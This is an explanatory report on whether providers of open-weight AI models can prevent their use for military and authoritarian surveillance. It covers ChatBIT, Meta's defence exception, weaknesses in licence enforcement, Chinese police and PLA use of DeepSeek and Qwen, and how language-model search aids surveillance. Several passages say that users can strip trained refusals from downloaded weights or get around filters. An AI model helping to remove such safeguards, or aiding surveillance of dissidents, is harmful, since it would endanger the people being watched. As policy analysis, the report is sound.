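# Open-weight AI models and whether providers can stop their use for authoritarian surveillance

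## ChatBIT and Meta's exception for US defence

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter on their own machines. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A hosted model runs on machines controlled by its provider or a cloud company, and people use it through an account. The provider is the company that makes a model and releases it or offers it as a service. Running a downloaded model on one's own machines is called local deployment. The provider receives no requests from a local deployment, so it cannot see who is using the model or what for.

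Providers publish binding lists of forbidden uses, called usage policies or acceptable use policies. In 2023, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reviewed the policies of ten leading developers. All ten disclosed what they permitted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced it, according to the center's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). Some providers forbid military work, and some forbid surveillance. The main concern here is authoritarian surveillance, meaning state monitoring of people to detect, deter or punish dissent, or to control an ethnic or religious group.

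People who download a model often change it before they use it. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch. Chinese researchers used it to turn a model from Meta, the owner of Facebook, into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT.

### The Reuters report

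On 1 November 2024, the news agency Reuters reported that six researchers had built ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models (Pomfret and Pang, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). The six had described their work that June in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal of the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Three of the six worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University, both civilian institutions. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, came from separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

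Zhang and colleagues focused on open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news and websites and is unrelated to open-source software. They argued that analysts could not rely on general language models for this work because such models hallucinate, or confidently make false statements. The team collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion parameters (weights). They hoped to extend ChatBIT later from intelligence analysis to strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making.

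*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Sunny Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, cites the ChatBIT paper in describing low-rank adaptation, a method of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Low-rank adaptation leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, a tall, narrow B and a short, wide A, whose product is added to W. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers, while a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows hold 80,000 in total.

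Nobody outside the project has shown that the PLA put ChatBIT to use. The researchers did not say whether it had entered service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities or computing power. China's defence ministry, the researchers and their institutions did not respond to Reuters. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security firm Recorded Future, Zoe Haver (2025) judged that the PLA had very likely adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence tasks. She was unsure how far the PLA would take this or how well it would work, and warned that people who build or sell such tools have a reason to exaggerate.

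### What the performance claim means

Zhang and colleagues tested ChatBIT against only one other model, Vicuna-13B, on questions of military knowledge. Vicuna is a general chatbot that a group of mostly American university researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's first LLaMA. The ChatBIT team scored both models with BLEU and ROUGE, two families of measures that compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer. ChatBIT scored higher on all four measures they reported.

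| Score | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Share of the answer's short word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for answers that are too short | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words in common | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Two-word sequences in common | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both, gaps allowed | 1.59 |

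These leads are modest on scales that usually run to 100, and the scores measure only how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. An answer that places a laboratory in Virginia overlaps almost completely with a reference that places it in Maryland, even though it is wrong. ChatBIT also had the easier task, since its makers trained it on military dialogues, while Vicuna's makers used general conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. A model tends to phrase its answers like the text it was trained on, whether or not they are more accurate. The scores are therefore consistent with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but they do not establish it.

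Cheung relays two examples, both chosen by the developers, that show the content of the models' answers more directly. ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave an in-depth explanation of a Chinese method of evaluating weapons systems, while Vicuna's was superficial.

Pomfret and Pang also wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then among the strongest models available. The percentage came from Vicuna's makers, who had compared Vicuna with the ChatGPT of early 2023 and used GPT-4 only as the judge. In LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team put 80 questions to several chatbots and had GPT-4 grade each answer out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". ChatBIT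 was not included, and its lead of two or three points over Vicuna in word overlap doesn't show how close ChatBIT came to GPT-4.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the project had achieved much. She told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) used to train most such models. Pineau was defending her employer's product, and her comparison is a little unfair because it sets fine-tuning data against the data for training a model from scratch. The ChatBIT team started from a model that Meta had already trained on a trillion tokens. Vicuna's makers had used only about 70,000 conversations, and they put the cost of training at around $300. The small dataset therefore doesn't show that the fine-tuning failed, but ChatBIT probably learned to answer in a military style more than it gained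 a large body of new military knowledge.

### Which Llama, and which licence

Which of Meta's rules applied depends on the model ChatBIT was built on, and accounts disagree about which model that was. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B, as does *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Haver gives "Llama 13B", as does another copy of the Reuters text, OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

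The evidence suggests that ChatBIT was built on the first LLaMA rather than Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues call their base model "LLaMA-13B" in both the Chinese and English abstracts, with no 2 and with the capitals Meta used for the original model. Pomfret and Pang date the release of their "Llama 2" to February 2023, but the release date in Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) is 18 July 2023. Cheung also identifies the base as Llama 2, but he describes a model with a trillion tokens of training data and a paper from February 2023, and both details belong to the first LLaMA.

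Meta offered access to that first model case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed only non-commercial research. It prohibited use for military purposes, biometric processing and "purposes of surveillance, including any research or development relating to surveillance". The restrictions also covered derivative works and any data the model produced, so they still applied to ChatBIT after fine-tuning. A research project with a military purpose broke the terms even if no soldier ever used the result.

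Reuters quoted a different text, in which Meta prohibits "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". That wording appears in Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which came with the later model. Both sets of terms prohibit military use, but only the first licence expressly bans surveillance. The Llama 2 policy has a narrower rule against collecting or inferring sensitive personal information without the rights and consents "required by applicable laws". A police force that makes its requests under a permissive national law could argue that it complies with this rule, an argument it could not have made under the first licence.

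Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the PLA was unauthorized and violated its acceptable use policy. Meta added that it took measures to prevent misuse, though it had few ways to enforce its terms once the weights were public. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) quotes a further statement in which Meta called the role of a "single, and outdated, version" of an American model irrelevant. Meta argued that China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States in technology, and that Chinese companies were releasing their own open models at least as fast as American ones. Meta was probably right that ChatBIT had little military importance. But its argument is in tension with its policy, since a ban matters little if the banned party has equally good models at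 home.

### The policing papers

ChatBIT, which received press attention, was built for military intelligence and has no known connection with monitoring Chinese citizens. Two other pieces of work from 2024 are closer to authoritarian surveillance.

One is a June 2024 paper on what Reuters translated as "intelligence policing". It described using Llama to process large amounts of data and improve police decisions. Reuters gave no title, but the description fits an article that Cheung cites, by Xu Weijun and two co-authors in the trade journal *China Security and Protection*. According to Cheung, police experts want a Llama-based system to do the clerical work of extracting information from reports, writing incident summaries and classifying events, so that officers can spend more time on emergencies. They also see value in a model that can read social media posts, surveillance transcripts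 and crime records together and suggest where police should act first.

The other comes from police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province on China's east coast. Cheng and Ye (2024), who wrote *Challenges and Reflections on the Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, work at the city's public security bureau, one of them in an AI research office. They say the goal of the national "smart public security" programme is to move police work from early warning to prediction, and they regard AI that learns and improves as the key to getting there. But they complain that, in practice, police forces often treat AI as a local showpiece, without an overall plan. Their own bureau had begun to experiment with AI models and to build the basic systems those models need.

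How much of this involved Llama is uncertain. Cheng and Ye name no model in their abstract, and the link to Llama comes from Cheung, who cites their study when discussing Llama-based policing. His heading refers to models "deployed" for predictive policing, but he writes in the text that the techniques are under study. The two papers are good evidence that Chinese police were interested in such models and were trying them out, but they do not show that a Llama system picked out people for the police.

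The interest is still significant because of the setting. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes Zhejiang as a regional hotspot for predictive policing, where authorities have worked since 2016 on a public security warning system that uses quantitative analysis of police intelligence. In Xinjiang, in China's far west, police use an older AI-driven system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It flags people as suspicious for reasons such as using a VPN, having too many children or keeping an unusual amount of fuel in a vehicle, and police have treated its alerts as grounds for detention. Nobody has tied Llama to that platform, but it is an example of how predictive policing can work in practice when police answer to no independent court or press.

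Meta's reply to Reuters did not cover this work, because Montgomery spoke of the PLA, which does not include China's police. If the research in the policing papers used the first LLaMA, it broke that model's ban on surveillance research. If it used Llama 2 or a later version, Meta would have had to rely on its narrower rule about personal information, or on its general bans on unlawful conduct and harassment.

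### The exception of November 2024

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making its Llama models available to US government agencies, including those working on defence and national security, and to private companies supporting them. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 partners, including the arms maker Lockheed Martin, the defence technology companies Anduril and Palantir, and the cloud providers Amazon Web Services and Microsoft.

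Some of the uses he described were mundane, such as Oracle building on Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents and Lockheed Martin using it to generate computer code. Scale AI, however, was fine-tuning Llama to support national security teams' missions, such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta's policy forbade this kind of use, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues hoped ChatBIT would one day do. Meyer noted in *Fortune* that the Chinese team had done much the same thing without Meta's permission. He also doubted that the announcement was a response to Reuters, since Meta could hardly have arranged so many partnerships in a couple of days.

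Clegg gave several reasons for the exception. He wrote that Meta, as an American company that owed part of its success to the country's democratic values, wanted to support the security of the United States and its closest allies, none of which he named. Language models could help to plan logistics, track terrorist financing and strengthen cyber defences. More broadly, he expected one open AI standard to spread around the world, as Linux and Android had, whether or not the United States took part, and China was racing to supply it. If American models became that standard, he argued, the world would build on openness and accountability. He added that countries using AI for national security had to do so ethically and in line with international law.

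RSIS counts the episode among cases in which companies that claim ethical principles appear to have ignored them, and says it shows how hard it is to hold private firms to account over military AI. The criticism has some merit. Meta's policy banned military use as one of the activities that risk death or bodily harm, and that risk remains when the user is American. Once Meta could waive the ban for a government it favoured, the ban determined who needed permission, rather than which work the company considered too dangerous for its models.

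Meta can answer that the owner of a work may license one party to do what it forbids another. Clegg's case rests on the view that a democracy bound by law should be treated differently from an authoritarian state. That position is coherent, and many people who dislike the PLA's use of Llama would share it. The PLA's use still breached the licence, but the exception did not increase Chinese researchers' access to the model, and a consistent ban would not have reduced it. However, Meta can no longer present its rule as neutral, which matters if it ever wants governments outside the American alliance to follow the rule voluntarily.

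Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) described the exception as an approval that Meta had granted to more than a dozen agencies and contractors. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) still bans military use, with no stated exemption for the US armed forces.

The debate in Washington was more about whether companies should release weights at all than about Meta's consistency. Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the Llama case as proof that Congress needed to pass the ENFORCE Act, a bill to extend export controls to AI. Meyer read Clegg's post partly as a response to that kind of pressure, meant to persuade the government that open models serve American security. Pentagon spokesman John Supple told Reuters that open-source models had benefits and drawbacks, and that the department would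 keep monitoring competitors' capabilities.

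## How usage rules work, and what is lost when weights are released

Provider policing means a provider's efforts to prevent, detect and punish forbidden uses of its models. It has four parts: a written rule, a model trained to refuse forbidden requests, monitoring of what users do, and a penalty for breaking the rule. A provider can use all four on a hosted model, though none works perfectly. Once people can download the weights, the provider still has the written rule but loses most of the rest.

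### The four parts of provider policing

A provider's usage policy binds people only if they have accepted it in some form. Users of a hosted model accept the provider's terms of service, which include the usage policy, when they open an account. With downloaded weights, the policy usually comes with a copyright licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, for example, requires users to follow a separate use policy and to keep a notice naming the licence in every copy they distribute.

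The rules for using a model can depend on how someone accesses it. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a post on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked what users were allowed to do with Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The reply was that Google's terms for online services and its Prohibited Use Policy applied, because Dawid_M was using Google's own service rather than downloaded weights.

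Providers also train their models to refuse requests that their usage policies ban. According to a 2024 survey of these policies by Kevin Klyman of the Stanford research centre CRFM, developers often filter forbidden material out of the training data, then use people's ratings of the model's answers to steer it away from banned requests. On a hosted model, they can also add filters that check each request and answer. Users still find ways around these measures, and Klyman concluded that even closed developers, whose models are available only as a service, probably cannot enforce their policies in many cases.

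The provider of a hosted model can change its filters for everyone at once. Neumann and Jones (2024) point out in *PRISM* that developers of open models give up that ability on release. Trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, but people who hold the weights can remove those refusals. Unlike the Llama 3 policy, Meta's use policy for Llama 4 forbids users to remove safety measures, but this is another written rule that Meta has to enforce.

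Neumann and Jones propose that developers of open-weight models supply small, separate models to screen requests and answers on the user's own machine. A licence could require users to keep these screening models up to date, and an online check could stop the main model from running if they didn't. This might suit a bank that wants privacy and protection against misuse by its staff. But a police force that didn't want the check could choose one of the many models released without it.

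Refusals are poorly suited to stopping surveillance in any case, because the purpose of a request is harder to recognise than when someone asks for bomb-making instructions. A request to summarise an incident report, or to list the people named in a set of messages, looks much the same whether it comes from a newspaper or the political police.

The provider of a hosted model can look for patterns across requests. For example, it can see that one account has submitted thousands of messages by members of the same ethnic group, and ask why. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) states that in November 2022 the company stopped requiring customers to register their applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring. Klyman warns that watching users closely can lead to breaches of their privacy. When a model is deployed locally, the provider can't monitor its use this way because it doesn't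 receive the requests.

If a provider finds a violation on a hosted model, it can limit the account's requests or close the account. Users may not learn why. In the 2023 review by Stanford CRFM, only two of the ten developers gave users any justification when they enforced a policy. A downloaded model runs without an account, so the provider can revoke the user's right to the model or sue, but the files keep working. The provider must also learn of the violation first. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* gives an email address for reporting violations, which helps only if someone outside the company notices one and reports it.

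### Running a model without its maker's knowledge

The memory a model needs depends mainly on how many weights it has and how many bits the computer uses to store each one. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits (half a byte), which stores each weight less precisely, it takes up 4 gigabytes. The model also needs some memory for the text it is processing. The 16-bit version fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card of the kind sold for video games, and the 4-bit version fits on many ordinary laptops.

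The loss of precision need not matter much. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* reports on compressed versions of a 30-billion-parameter model that the company released in August 2026. The smaller version takes up about 17 gigabytes and did 1% worse on average across 15 benchmarks than the uncompressed model. Much larger models no longer need a data centre either. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), a model with 816 billion parameters runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A police department could afford these computers, though they are expensive for a household.

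The maker of an open-weight model plays no part in running it and receives no record of its use. A user downloads the weights, often from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and can copy them to a computer with no internet connection. A program on that computer loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into numbers and calculates the answer. Hugging Face counted about 137,000 downloads of the compressed version of Muse Glimmer in a month, but that figure does not show how many further copies people made or what they used them for.

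OpenAI is in the same position with gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI does not offer them through its own service, so people run them on machines they control or through other companies' clouds. A cloud company may be able to see its customers' requests, but OpenAI cannot see them directly.

Providers present this as an advantage. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) promotes "local, private execution" to developers who want control over where their models run. Many of these developers have good reasons, such as keeping medical records inside a hospital. A provider could not make the police bureau's requests visible to itself again without also being able to see the hospital's.

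### What the policies banned in 2024

The wording of a provider's written rule matters more if that rule is all the provider can keep. Klyman's survey found that few of the rules dealt with surveillance. For a list of developers, Klyman looked for binding restrictions in their terms of service, then in the licences of their main models, and then in separate documents that either of these referred to. This search produced 30 policies, current in April 2024. Klyman read them line by line, listed 127 distinct kinds of forbidden use, and recorded which policies explicitly named each one.

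Of the 30 policies, 26 mentioned misinformation and 26 mentioned harassment, though not always the same 26. Seven mentioned surveillance. Klyman named five developers that prohibited some types of it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and AI2, a non-profit research institute. The survey classed only AI2 of the five as open, and AI2's ban singled out military surveillance. A policy that didn't mention surveillance could still cover some of it, since all 30 prohibited unlawful content and 21 had a rule about privacy.

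Open developers listed 24.5 forbidden uses on average and closed developers 20. Klyman suggested that this is partly because many open developers reused standard licences with long lists of restrictions, and partly because a developer may lose less from a ban it cannot enforce against individual users. The survey also left out open developers with no policy, which raises the open average.

Neumann and Jones used the same data but their own classification of developers as open or closed, and compared the policies by type of harm. Closed developers had more rules in most categories, including malicious and illegal activities (5.23 against 4.46). Open developers had more on sensitive and high-risk applications (2.23 against 1.11), a group that includes many threats to national security. Neither count shows convincingly that one side was stricter. Klyman's gap of 4.5 rules is small compared with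 the variation within each group, where the standard deviations were 13.5 for open developers and 15.1 for closed ones. The number of rules also doesn't show whether a policy bans surveillance. Meta's policy had 44 forbidden uses, the joint highest among open developers, but did not ban surveillance by name.

### Current terms for American open models

The terms of the main American open-weight models have since moved further from an outright ban. Several providers now use permissive licences, the best known of which are Apache 2.0 and MIT. These licences allow almost any use and list no forbidden purposes.

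| Model | Terms | Rule on monitoring people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before version 4 | Google's own terms and use policy | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent |
| Llama 4 (2025) | Meta's own licence and use policy | No collecting or inferring of private or sensitive information, unless the user has the right to do so under applicable law |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy | None, beyond a duty to obey applicable law |
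| Gemma 4 (2026) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |
| Muse Glimmer (2026) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has the only rule in the table that would clearly cover a state watching its critics. The rule bans monitoring people without their consent, with no exception for monitoring that local law permits. Another rule in the same policy, on sensitive personal information, does depend on what "applicable laws" require. The *Gemma Terms of Use* made the policy binding on people who downloaded the models.

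Google dropped that arrangement in April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 and told developers they could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". However, NVIDIA, which offers a trial of a 2026 Gemma model on its website, lists the old Gemma policy beside the Apache licence. Google's announcement is better evidence of its intent, but a cautious company might still want to ask which terms apply.

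Meta's Llama 4 policy doesn't mention surveillance. It bans espionage, but that usually means spying on other states and organisations, and a government would deny that the term covers domestic policing. The rule on personal information is more relevant, and Meta has loosened it slightly. Users of Llama 2 and Llama 3 needed the "rights and consents" required by law, while users of Llama 4 need only a right obtained "in accordance with applicable law".

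OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss is two sentences long. In one, OpenAI says it hopes people will use its tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically", and in the other, users agree to obey all applicable law. OpenAI's rules for hosted customers are much stricter. In October 2025, it listed law enforcement, migration and national security among the areas where these customers may not automate high-stakes decisions without human review. A police force that used ChatGPT to decide whom to detain, with no officer checking the decisions, would break that rule. Doing the same with a downloaded copy of gpt-oss would not break the gpt-oss policy, provided that the law allowed it.

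Meta now uses similar terms for its smaller models. The model card for Muse Glimmer calls unlawful use "out-of-scope" and refers developers to a usage policy. Klyman notes that model cards are not enforceable contracts, so calling a use out of scope is weaker than prohibiting it. Muse Spark Open has its own licence, which Meta's announcement describes only as having "limited commercial terms".

A duty to obey the law can restrain a private company that spies on its customers. It is weak against a state, as is Llama 2's rule on personal information, because national law may permit or even require the surveillance. Klyman cites Chinese regulatory guidance from February 2024 that lists 31 risks which providers of generative AI must guard against, including subversion of state power. A Chinese police bureau looking for subversive posts could say it was enforcing the law. "Applicable law" might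 also include American trade rules, which Meta mentions in its terms. Those rules could make it unlawful for certain foreign bodies to have a model at all, but they would not protect people from surveillance by anyone else.

### The difficulty of enforcing a licence

Even a clear ban would face legal obstacles. A copyright licence permits copying or adaptation that copyright would otherwise forbid, so it has force only if copyright protects the work. Klyman reports that nobody is sure whether copyright protects model weights. The doubt arises because copyright generally covers what human authors create, whereas an automatic process sets the weights during training. A provider without copyright could still sue someone for breach of contract, but only if they had agreed to the contract.

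That is a serious limit because copies spread. Suppose a university downloads a model, fine-tunes it and gives it to a software company, which sells it to a police bureau. The provider has an agreement with the university and perhaps with nobody else. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, tried to solve this with a licence that requires anyone who passes on a model to impose the same restrictions on the recipient. Klyman describes a legal argument that such clauses are ineffective because the university has no duty to enforce them against the company and the provider cannot sue anyone further down the chain.

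If the final user is a foreign state body, the provider also has to overcome state immunity. American law generally shields foreign states from lawsuits in American courts, with an exception for commercial activity. A provider could argue, perhaps successfully, that accepting a software licence is a commercial act. It would still need evidence of what the state body did on its own machines, and a way to collect damages, which might be small because the provider gave the model away. An American court cannot make a police bureau in Zhejiang delete a file, and a Chinese court is unlikely to do so.

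It is hard to tell from what the companies publish whether any has sued a user over a forbidden use of downloaded weights. When Klyman wrote, the EU's AI Act required providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies, but not to enforce them.

Licences still influence users who face legal or commercial risk. Klyman expected private companies to comply with open models' usage policies because of the legal risk, and observed that most users do not want to do what the policies forbid. Meta's Llama licences add to the risk by making users cover any third-party claim against Meta over their use of the model. A surveillance contractor with American customers, investors or offices would have reason to worry about a ban that a police bureau could ignore. The same caution gives providers a commercial reason to drop their bans, because a client's lawyers may recommend a model without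 any, as Klyman noted.

Cloud companies that host open models are easier for a provider to reach than anonymous downloaders, and they can see who their customers are. But they tend to leave compliance to those customers. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the licence and use policy for each model on its service and states that customers are responsible for complying. Checking compliance would be a large task because the policies differ so much. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers at the time of Klyman's survey, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the 127 kinds of use. Klyman found little evidence that hosts had used the available filtering tools to enforce developers' policies.

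## Chinese open models in policing and military work

A Chinese agency can now run a good language model on its own machines without breaking Meta's rules, so the police researchers who wrote about Llama in 2024 would have little reason to choose it today. At least seven Chinese developers release open-weight models that are strong in coding, reasoning and image recognition, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. The best known are DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, and Alibaba, the technology company that makes the Qwen models.

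### Licences without forbidden uses

DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026), and Alibaba released its Qwen3 family under Apache 2.0 in April 2025. Both licences are permissive, so a police bureau that runs one of these models on its case files does not break the provider's rules.

DeepSeek originally released its V3 model, in December 2024, under a licence that banned military use. A PLA institute that used the original V3 was therefore breaking a Chinese company's rule, much as ChatBIT's makers had broken Meta's. DeepSeek dropped the ban when it released R1, a reasoning model, under the MIT licence in January 2025, and it released an updated V3 under the same licence that March.

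Some models sold as DeepSeek are still subject to an American company's terms. DeepSeek made the small versions of R1 by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. The version with 70 billion parameters is a Llama model, so Meta's policy still applies to an office that runs it.

The restrictions in newer Chinese licences are commercial. Some licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. The terms of DeepSeek's hosted service prohibited content that subverts state power when Klyman surveyed them in 2024. That rule protects the government from DeepSeek's users, and the police could cite it to justify monitoring them.

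The licence is only part of DeepSeek's appeal. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that PLA researchers credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on Huawei's Ascend chips, which are less powerful than the best foreign ones. Chinese officials and scholars also present the model as a political achievement, because it reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. The PLA would therefore probably prefer a Chinese model even if Meta lifted its ban.

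### What the military has tried to buy

Cheung and Lau searched a PLA procurement platform and found dozens of notices over six months in which buyers explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the platform's notices, which number about 25,000 a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months. But that total includes purchases such as food, fuel and furniture, so the share is a poor measure of how important DeepSeek is to the PLA's AI projects. The platform is also public, so it doesn't show what the PLA buys in secret.

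Private companies won most of the contracts to build these tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker that is eligible for classified work and mainly uses Huawei processors. A company like this can download DeepSeek's weights, install them on its own hardware and sell the result to the PLA without asking DeepSeek.

A senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official cited more than 150 procurement records for the PLA and other bodies, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List DeepSeek* (2025). The records are good evidence that the military wants the model but weak evidence that DeepSeek agreed to supply it, because a buyer can name an open-weight model in a procurement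 record without the developer's agreement. The official may have had other evidence.

*China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) describes more recent notices from the House report of November 2026. In October 2024, the PLA asked for GLM, a family of models from the Beijing company Zhipu, to run on a military office network. In January 2026, it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development with both Qwen and DeepSeek. In July, it asked for DeepSeek for a cyber range, where staff practise attacking and defending computers, and, in a separate notice, for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records.

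A PLA notice from May 2026 required four Chinese model families to run entirely on an internal network without internet access. DeepSeek and Alibaba would then know no more about the PLA's use of their models than Meta knew about ChatBIT. All of these notices are requests to buy, and IANS points out that the committees named no real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Annex A of the House report describes a more direct relationship. The committees wrote that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They understood the bureau's work to include cyber espionage and signals intelligence, meaning the interception of communications. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.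 If the committees are right, Zhipu works with the unit and has no wish to police it, even if it can see a forbidden use.

Articles by PLA researchers describe what they hope to do with these models, and some of the claims are hard to believe. Cheung and Lau cite researchers who suggest that DeepSeek is small enough to run on drones, and others who warn that R1 is too large for small platforms while V3 is more compact. But DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, and both have 671 billion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, either would need about 335 gigabytes of memory, far more than a small drone carries. The researchers may have meant the small versions based on Qwen and Llama. Some openly reported problems, including unstable advice, overly aggressive target assignment and tests on samples too small to trust.

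A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research.

### Police pilots

By early March 2025, weeks after R1's release, 72 Chinese provincial and city governments had deployed DeepSeek, according to a Chinese think tank cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). They used it for civilian work. Guiyang, a city in the south-west, added it to a chatbot, a complaints hotline and a system for dispatching emergency services, while Beijing used it to help people register businesses. Thome found no evidence at that point that the state was using DeepSeek for surveillance or military work, though she thought both were highly likely to follow.

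Seven months later, Cheung and Lau did find police interest, mostly in Chinese policing journals. Police were piloting DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the ground. One article proposed analysing traffic flows, online behaviour and demographic information together to find emerging trouble spots. Another, in the *Journal of Guangzhou Police College*, linked DeepSeek to "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for preventing unrest.

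These articles are good evidence of what police researchers want, but their authors have reason to overstate how useful a fashionable tool is. Cheung and Lau write that most applications were still pilots and that police used DeepSeek mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. The claim about pilots is consistent with the rest of their evidence. For the claim about basic tasks, they cite *The Sentinel State* by Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies Chinese surveillance. It was published in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, so it can show that Chinese policing relies heavily on manpower but not how officers now use DeepSeek. Drafting is a plausible main use, since many offices first use language models for it, but nobody seems to have measured this.

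Even document drafting can cause harm in a political police force. If a model halves the time an officer needs to write up an interview with a dissident, the officer can interview more dissidents.

### How language models fit into surveillance

Cameras, phone records and informants collect information, and people have always had to read most of it. Language models reduce that work.

*China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times investigation, gives the clearest account of this in video surveillance. Olcott reviewed 12 tenders from local authorities and interviewed people familiar with the contracts. Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, now sells products that let an operator type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage. Its earlier system could retrieve footage automatically only if the police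 already had a corresponding image.

The usual way to build such a search is to train two models together on pictures with captions. One turns an image into a list of numbers, or vector, **v**, and the other turns a phrase into a vector **q** of the same length. Training adjusts both models until a picture and its own caption produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction. When an operator types a phrase, the system compares **q** with the stored vector of every image by calculating

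cos θ = (**q** · **v**) / (|**q**| |**v**|),

which is close to 1 when the two directions nearly coincide. It then shows the images with the highest scores. Because the phrase can be almost anything, the police no longer need a suspect before they search. They could look for everyone who held up a blank sheet of paper, as protesters did in several Chinese cities in 2022.

Text models such as DeepSeek and Qwen can help combine police records. A bureau may hold incident reports, hotel registrations and interview notes in separate systems and different formats. A language model can read each document and extract the names, addresses, number plates and dates into one table, and an ordinary database can then link the entries. But the model may merge two people with the same name or invent a detail, and an officer who sees only the finished profile cannot easily notice such errors.

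The newer cameras also issue alerts for behaviour such as erratic driving, crowds gathering, unauthorised entry or lingering near a bridge, which may be a sign of suicidal intent. Such alerts can save lives, and Olcott notes that China's existing camera networks have improved responses to fires and floods. But alerts for rare events include many false alarms. Suppose cameras watch a million people in a day, and ten of them are about to do what the police fear. A system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will produce nine correct alerts and about a thousand wrong ones. A wrong alert about a political gathering can bring the police to someone's door, which is more serious than sending an officer on a short walk to a bridge.

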